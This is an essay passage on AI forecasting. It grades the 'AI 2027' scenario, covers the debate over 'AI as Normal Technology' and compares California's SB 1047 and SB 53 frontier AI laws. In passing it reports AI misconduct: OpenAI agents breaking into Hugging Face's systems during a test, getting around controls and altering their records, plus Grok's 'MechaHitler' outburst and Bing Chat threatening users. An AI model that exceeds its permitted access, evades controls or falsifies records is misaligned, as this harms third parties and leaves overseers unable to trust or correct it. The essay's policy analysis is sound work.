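| AI could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons | Seemingly on track |

The last grade is doubtful, because Lifland and Kokotajlo based it on biological safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted only as a precaution.

To combine dollars, test scores and computing power in one figure, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each had moved compared with the scenario. The idea is roughly

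pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time events took

If something happens after six months in the scenario and after nine in reality, the pace of real events is 6 ÷ 9, or 67 per cent, of the scenario's. The average pace across categories of prediction was about 65 per cent for 2025.

The result changes by up to 19 points depending on how the graders average. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo sensibly preferred to average by category, because they wanted to track what AI can do and computing power is only an indirect sign of that.

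The project revised its figure for 2025 towards 75 per cent in July 2026, and in August it put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. Dividing the scenario's intervals by that pace gives new dates. Counting from April 2025, the scenario has 21 months until AI begins to take over coding completely and 33 months until superintelligence.

| Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
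|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

These dates are probably too early even if the scenario is otherwise right. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they pushed back the period from coding automation to superintelligence, placing it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts for full coding automation were later still, with medians of 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

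### What the grade leaves out

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they do not seem to have been lenient. They described progress on SWE-bench as surprisingly slow, while *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an independent reader, called the prediction for that test "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82 per cent in September 2025. The reader was generous, since the forecast covered only a few months and started from a score of 72 per cent.

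A more serious problem is that a changed estimate of the past can look like slow progress. The estimated speed-up of AI companies' software research scored only 17 per cent. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a grader explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up itself, not of how fast it was growing. Suppose forecasters thought that AI made research 10 per cent faster in April and predicted 20 per cent by December. They later decide that the figures were 2 and 12 per cent. The speed-up grew by 10 points, as predicted, but measured from the original estimate of 10 per cent it grew by only 2 points, which is 20 per cent of the predicted pace.

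Benchmark scores may also be weak evidence of when AI will transform the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores but different dates for human-level AI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

The grade does not cover the steps that matter most. Kokotajlo and colleagues based their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in computing power, methods and test scores. The events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, which then produces better AI that speeds it up further. Existing trends can continue on schedule for two years without AI research speeding up in this way, so a pace of 65 or even 100 per cent in 2025 is weak evidence of whether it will.

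No one can yet grade the claims about the goals of advanced systems either. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that people cannot check whether a model shares its developers' goals in the way they check a benchmark score. A related prediction, that no incident with a released model in 2025 would be as extreme as those of the previous two years, was too optimistic. That July, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo were unsure whether to count this, because users had partly provoked it.

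### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing. They doubt that new abilities quickly change the world, because researchers must first invent a method, companies must build products with it, people must decide to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work to benefit. Each step takes time, and a better model speeds up only some of them.

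"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. Factories benefited little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

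"AI as Normal Technology" predicts even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. It cites Epic's original sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals despite good results in the company's own tests. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes, as a chess program learns from millions of lost games.

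In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control advanced AI through institutions as well as through the design of the models. Companies can audit AI systems, limit what those systems can access and install automatic cut-offs, and regulators can punish companies that don't. They think markets help too. Waymo, which they consider the most cautious of four self-driving car companies, was also the most successful, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close.

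This gives them an answer to stories about a machine that takes an order too literally. A robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might steal them. Its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with something important. The argument works less well for a system that behaves properly until it has more power, because its faults would not show up early in minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly with the help of AI.

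### Whether "speculative" risks are different

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own misdirected goals a speculative risk, meaning its true probability may be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They were uncertain whether it was on course to hit, and more measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war within a decade is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to remove the doubt. They group the AI catastrophe with the asteroid because the case for it rests on assumptions that research could test.

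Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", replied for the AI Futures Project in 2025. His *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that there is a clear line between the two kinds of risk. He argues that someone who knew the future would put the chance of nuclear war at 0 or 100 per cent, just as for the asteroid. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for one before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. Alexander adds that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry that AI will erode trust in society, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

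The distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but it is not a reason to ignore a risk. Suppose a danger has a 90 per cent chance of being impossible and a 10 per cent chance of being real, in which case it has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The overall probability is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. Someone deciding today whether to buy protection should treat this like any other 2 per cent risk. But research is more useful here, because it might show that the protection is unnecessary or that the risk is really 20 per cent.

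Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the numbers because, they say, AI catastrophes lack the record of similar past events that car accidents have and the exact model that poker has, so estimates of their probability are only personal judgements. Alexander answers with the example of the early weeks of COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters", who trusted that the world seldom changes quickly. Alexander thinks that people who dismissed the pandemic as too speculative mistook deep uncertainty for safety.

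COVID-19 is only one case, and Alexander chose it because the people who worried were right. He acknowledges that other scares came to nothing. COVID-19 was also easier to forecast than AI, since earlier pandemics had shown how viruses spread. But he is right that a lack of reliable probabilities does not make inaction the safe choice.

Alexander also goes further than the text he criticises when he says Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to neglect speculative risks, and he admits that this is his interpretation. They recommend funding research to reduce the uncertainty, as well as early-warning systems. Astronomers did much the same with YR4, and they had seven years before the possible impact. More measurement is enough only if it produces an answer while there is still time to prepare.

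### Preparing for a world nobody can describe

Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan beyond the advanced but controllable AI they describe. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

Alexander takes this comparison to mean a delay of perhaps 50 to 100 years, though "AI as Normal Technology" gives no dates. Even a danger that far off would be a problem for today's children, he argues, so people should start taking sensible steps. He cites climate change, antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in large cities as problems that earlier generations should have tackled sooner.

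His examples support early action only where people know what to do. Doctors knew decades ago that they could slow antibiotic resistance by prescribing fewer antibiotics. Nobody knows as clearly how to control a superintelligence, and Russell's comparison with an asteroid was weak for the same reason. Alexander accepts that the benefits of preparation shrink as the future gets harder to foresee, but argues that some remain.

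Alexander also disputes the claim that AI spreads slowly. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, many of them presumably without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. More importantly, he says that "AI 2027" does not depend on most of the economy adopting AI, but mainly on AI companies, the government and the armed forces doing so. AI companies face few of the barriers that slow a hospital.

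### How Narayanan and Kapoor answered

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor declined to reply to Alexander point by point. They thought he had mostly talked past them and that another rebuttal would do the same to him. They therefore did not directly answer his criticism of the term "speculative risk".

Narayanan and Kapoor did address self-improving AI, which Alexander considers the main disagreement. They don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because they think the limits on building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. But they admitted that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

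They also argued that people can have access to a tool without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT users first got models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. This seems far below Alexander's 76 per cent, but the survey questions were different. A doctor who uses ChatGPT to check one treatment plan a month could count as a user in one survey and not in the other.

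When the AI Futures team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025. That prediction is vague enough that people may disagree about whether it has come true. Narayanan and Kapoor say that more detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the view of AI behind "AI 2027".

### Resilience and restriction

Since nobody can settle these disagreements in advance, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that do some good whoever is right. They call this resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. Their essay compares how several policies would turn out.

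| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Risk research, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger defences | Helps | Helps |
| Openly published models, more competition | Helps | May make AI harder to control |
| Limiting who may build or have powerful AI | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | May help to contain it |

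Alexander supports much of the first row and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75 per cent allies, but he disagrees with them about the other two rows. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging openness and competition for now, while preparing to change course. That is reasonable if a warning would come in time, but a government that later restricts the publication of models can affect only future ones, because people will already have copied those published earlier.

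Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers justified extraordinary regulation. They replied that a government measure is more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened;
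- it restricts people who would not cause the harm, such as a company whose product others might misuse;
- it avoids the normal democratic process, for example by executive order.

"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't reject all restrictions on powerful AI, but it says that each needs a stronger justification and doubts that they would work for long. Inspectors can limit nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and openly published models are only months behind the best private ones. A government would therefore need ever stricter rules to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

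Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen the targets of attacks. Companies made computers safer by paying people who reported flaws and by testing their own software with automated tools that attackers could also use. Governments could pay for similar testing at hospitals, schools and power companies. They could also guard against biological attacks by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

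"AI as Normal Technology" concedes that criminals do not have to wait for slow organisations to change. The slow adoption of electricity is therefore no reason to expect misuse to arrive slowly. The paper also admits that governments have neglected resilience, because it needs money, new laws and cooperation between many agencies.

That weakens the contrast between resilience and restriction. If hospitals need two years to secure their computers, a few months' delay in releasing a dangerous model is worth having, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that delay can help in the short run. Resilience also takes a long time to build, so a government that adopts it has to start before the harm is visible, as Alexander also wants.

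### What the evidence of 2026 supports

Adoption figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor. On one Census Bureau question, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If that rate continued, it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. But a count of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much each one uses it. It is also weak evidence against "AI 2027", in which adoption by a few AI companies matters most.

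Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied programmers, who have adopted AI faster than most people. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if the delays lie outside coding. Suppose a team spends 40 per cent of its time on each release coding, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast. Each release then takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2.8, or about 74 per cent, of the original time, so the team can publish about 35 per cent more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could publish only 67 per cent more.

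The same limit applies to AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff typically said AI had doubled their coding productivity. They infer a much smaller effect on research as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for computing power to run experiments. For the multiplier in "AI 2027" to keep rising, AI has to take over other research work too, including deciding which experiments are worth running.

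In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Yet the company has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. The rapid growth in Claude's share resembles the "AI 2027" scenario, but the lack of a doubling is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The result is so far consistent with both views, because "AI 2027" puts the speed-up in software research at only 1.9 times at the end of 2026.

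Measured capabilities do not show which view is right either. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise 14 points to 17.5, assuming the index tracks progress evenly. The observed rate lies between the old trend and the faster one in "AI 2027", and the difference is too small to mean much. "AI as Normal Technology" allows for fast technical progress in any case.

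Time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, should have been a sharper test. At the scenario's speed, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected models to complete coding tasks of about 120 hours (three working weeks) with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. METR's June estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 50 per cent reliability ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. On the simple curve described earlier, with b equal to 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, or about 3 to 68 hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months, as Anthropic estimated that June in *When AI builds itself*, the 80 per cent horizon will reach somewhere between 8 and 190 hours by December. That measurement is too poor to show whether the prediction is badly wrong or comfortably right.

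The Hugging Face breach is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The breach happened during a test, before OpenAI had released the most capable model involved. OpenAI's response is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of an institution that learns from accidents, but it came after another company had been harmed.

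AI revenue has also grown faster than "AI as Normal Technology" might suggest. "AI 2027" forecast that the leading company would earn $55 billion a year in 2026, and Reuters, citing a source, reported that August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. The scenario's forecast that the leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion looks too high, since Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. High revenue shows strong demand for AI, but it doesn't show that customers have become much more productive.

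Narayanan and Kapoor made one testable prediction about AI's abilities, which was that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This result counts somewhat against the prediction but does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that charitable donations are a poor test, because people often give willingly.

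The speed of AI research will be a better test in 2027. "AI 2027" has that speed nearly doubling by the end of 2026. If events move at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, the near-doubling should arrive between March and October 2027. If no leading company has seen such a speed-up by the end of 2027, even with AI writing most of its code, the mechanism behind the scenario will look much weaker. If research does speed up and keeps accelerating, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to show that the outside limits they rely on still hold.

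## California's frontier AI laws: legislating before harm is seen

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that was extraordinary in Kapoor and Narayanan's sense, because it placed restrictions on developers to prevent harm that had not yet happened and that other people might cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asked a group of experts how the state should handle such risks, and a year later signed a milder law. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, which dealt with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

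### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model if training it took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied if someone spent more than $10 million, and at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, on further training of a model it already covered. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms", which it defined as:

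- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm caused by its model repeating a public textbook.

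Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have set out how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed and make senior staff responsible for following it. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

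### Whether the bill legislated for science fiction

Opponents of SB 1047 included Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California, who wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the letter. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the bill's critics. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation" and drive talent out of the state, according to Linklaters' *A Delicate Balance*.

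Wiener told KQED, "It's not science fiction at all." He said people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. That was a fair point about attackers' intentions, but he assumed that AI would help them, which critics wanted him to prove. Nobody had measured this effect well in 2024, and the largest laboratory trial since then was inconclusive.

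A model committing crimes on its own was the most speculative harm on the bill's list. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test, though nobody had asked them to. The break-in was far less serious than mass casualties, but it was the kind of conduct the bill described.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He wanted safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors, but he thought this bill was the wrong approach.

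One of Newsom's reasons was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous, he argued, and the public might feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

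The studies of hospitals and automated cars support Newsom's point about use, since the same sepsis model produced far more false alarms at some hospitals than at others. But a law that applied only to high-risk uses would not have covered the help with a weapon that a person can get from an ordinary chatbot, or the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Newsom also complained that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A trajectory includes where something is heading, so he was asking for a forecast based on measurements, not for proof that the harm had already occurred. This was a less strict standard than the one in Lofgren's letter.

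The Office of Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd", and complained that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough. In thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a supporter adds that the bill's main effect would have been to make anyone who spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow safety protocols, which Newsom said he wanted. This is a good defence of the protocols, but the lack of evidence mattered much more for the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, because developers and regulators had no agreed test for that risk.

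### How the expert group treated unseen risks

Newsom asked three academics to advise him: Li, who had criticised the bill; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill, but argued that lawmakers need not wait for harm to occur before acting. It wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

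That example is easier than the case of AI, because physicists can calculate the force of an explosion and nobody can do the same for a future model. Bommasani and colleagues therefore relied more on three historical comparisons:

- The early internet. Its designers built it for a small community that trusted one another. By 1976 researchers had documented 339 computer crimes, and in 1988 a student's program infected 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. A court punished the student, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to remove as businesses moved online.
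- Tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm while they told the public that the science was uncertain. In 1998 the companies agreed to a settlement that would cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.
- Fossil fuels. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and expected its concentration to grow by a quarter by 2000. Oil companies later made fairly accurate climate models of their own, but continued to stress uncertainty in public.

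These cases show that waiting can do harm and that companies sometimes hide what they know. They do not show how often early action is wasted, because in all three the people who gave warnings were right. The tobacco and oil companies also had the evidence in their files, so a duty to disclose would have revealed it, but an AI developer may not know what its next model will be able to do. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

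They also give examples of regulation that worked, including seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States required it in new cars from 1968, and it has since saved almost 9,000 lives a year. The example shows that safety rules need not ruin an industry. But regulators could count road deaths before they acted, so it is weak evidence about regulating harms that nobody has seen.

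The group mainly recommended ways to get more evidence. In a 2024 index, 14 large developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for openness about how their models affected society. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to publish more about both. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, whom companies could ban for testing a model's safety, and for employees who report dangers. Existing laws often protect employees only when they report a breach of the law, and a company that ignores its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

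Bommasani and colleagues also proposed a system for reporting incidents, similar to those for aircraft and vaccines. With such a system, regulators do not have to list every danger in advance, since they learn about new ones from the reports. They advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports would not bury serious ones. They also warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it.

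### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, in July 2025 to include the group's findings. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 uses about the same training-compute threshold as SB 1047, but it reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every covered developer must publish a report of basic facts, such as intended uses, when it releases a new model. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law protects employees who report dangers. The table compares the two bills, with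 deadlines taken from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of frontier models with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer chooses its own standards and publishes them |
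| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Two of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 apply equally to SB 53, which he signed. It too leaves out smaller models and does not distinguish between high-risk and low-risk uses. But SB 53 demands less of developers. If legislators cover the wrong models, a disclosure law creates some unnecessary paperwork or misses some information, whereas a ban on release could keep a useful model off the market.

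SB 53 also requires little of developers that do little to manage catastrophic risks. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, and developers have only to explain "whether and how" they manage those risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest of the large developers, and about 0.005 per cent for OpenAI, whose annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025. A company would probably worry less about the penalty than about its reputation or a plaintiff's lawyer using a false statement against it.

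Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which a rule based on public use would not require. The Hugging Face breach showed why officials might want to know about unreleased models.

It is less clear that SB 53 would have required a report of the breach itself. As the National Law Review summarises the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, and no one has reported that the breach caused either. It is also an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, and some altered their records, but lawyers could dispute whether this was deception. SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, provided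 that this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A narrow definition keeps out trivial reports, as the expert group wanted, but it can also keep out near misses, which can warn of harms that have not happened yet.

The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous summaries of the incidents each year, starting in 2027, so the law's first year has not yet given the public the incident evidence the law was meant to produce.

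### When evidence comes too late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the choice Newsom faced as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of their effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. The dilemma is worst for the newest abilities because scientists know the least about them.

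Casper and colleagues think that people who demand strong evidence before any regulation make the dilemma worse. They mainly argue that much of the evidence belongs to the companies that the law would regulate. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause, so other researchers could not learn from it. If proof of danger would come from disclosure, lawmakers who wait for that proof before requiring disclosure will never have enough.

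Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault can help the other side in court. Such advice gives companies a reason to keep staff from writing down dangers. A legal duty to document risks would prevent this, but only if companies also had to look for risks. SB 53 is weak here because a developer that doesn't assess internal risks has no assessment to summarise.

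The evidence on AI harms would be biased even without secrecy, because some harms are easier to study than others. Researchers can easily count openly racist answers from a chatbot, but they have more trouble detecting subtle differences in how it describes people from different groups. They can also study familiar harms more easily than new ones. Lawmakers who rely only on existing evidence will therefore neglect harms that are hard to measure, including some that are already happening.

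Casper and colleagues also compare current calls for evidence with the tobacco and oil companies' campaigns to delay regulation. They put a line from Lofgren's letter beside lines from a doctor's 1965 testimony on smoking and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which. The lines sound alike, but sometimes more evidence really is needed, and the resemblance cannot show whether it was needed for AI in 2024.

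Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify delaying substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and commissioning independent risk assessments. By February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 of these at least in part, while the United States as a whole had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

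### How early rules can go wrong

There are also good arguments for waiting, some of them from the history of SB 1047. The investor Martin Casado, quoted by Casper and colleagues, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds beyond those of ordinary computer systems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that nobody can design controls for a superintelligence that does not exist, and that trying to do so lets large companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety.

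Rules for future systems depend on guesses about what those systems will be like. SB 1047 identified dangerous models by how much they cost to train. Within months of the veto, developers were making large gains by letting models use more computing power while answering, which does not count as training. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 also showed that developers now needed much less computing power to reach a given level of performance. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed SB 1047's computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum training cost was written into the bill and could rise only with inflation. Newsom was right to worry that the bill would miss dangerous models that were cheap to train, since legislators would have had to amend the law to cover them.

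Supporters of a threshold can answer that the other measures are available too late. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use, but it can test the model's abilities only after training and count its users only after release. Lawmakers who want a law to apply before training therefore have few other measures to choose from.

The effect on small developers is also harder to judge than either side suggested. Wiener pointed out that the $100 million minimum would exempt most startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). That is true of the direct costs, but many startups build on models that larger companies publish, and SB 1047 would have required those companies to take reasonable care over modified versions too. A cautious company might have stopped publishing its models, and startups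 well below the threshold would then have lost models they relied on.

Bad rules can also be hard to remove. Auditors and compliance staff come to depend on them for work, and large companies that have already paid to comply may be glad that new competitors must do the same. The expert group's lesson from the internet, that early choices last, also applies to badly designed laws. Legislators could reduce the danger by giving a law an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make the case for it again.

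### Whether disclosure solves the problem

Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence that later regulation will need. This approach escapes the dilemma for the decision about whether to gather evidence. A duty to report incidents is useful whether AI proves very dangerous or fairly safe, because people find out sooner in either case. The duty adds little burden for developers, since the largest already publish safety frameworks, and legislators can repeal it without much loss.

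SB 53 only postpones the decision whether to restrict a model. It does not say what the state will do if the reports are alarming, so legislators will have to argue about the response when such reports arrive. If a developer had reported a worrying incident in January 2026, state officials would have seen the report within 15 days, but they would have needed new legal powers to do much about it. The public would learn of the incident in 2027 at the earliest. If legislators then moved as fast as they did with SB 53, a new law could take effect in January 2028, two years after the incident. If AI agents' time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic has estimated, they would double six times over those two years, a 64-fold increase.

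Postponing legislation is reasonable for harms that grow gradually, such as AI-assisted fraud, because legislators can learn from early reports what to fix. Waiting is much riskier when a harm could be catastrophic the first time it happens. Legislators then have to rely on risk assessments and near misses for useful evidence, and SB 53's provisions on these leave the most to developers' discretion.

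Legislators could shorten the delay by deciding in advance what should happen after a report. For example, the law could require independent audits of any developer whose model had evaded its controls, even if nobody was hurt. Legislators would have to choose that trigger on weak evidence, but a poor choice would put almost no burden on developers until one of them had such an incident to report.
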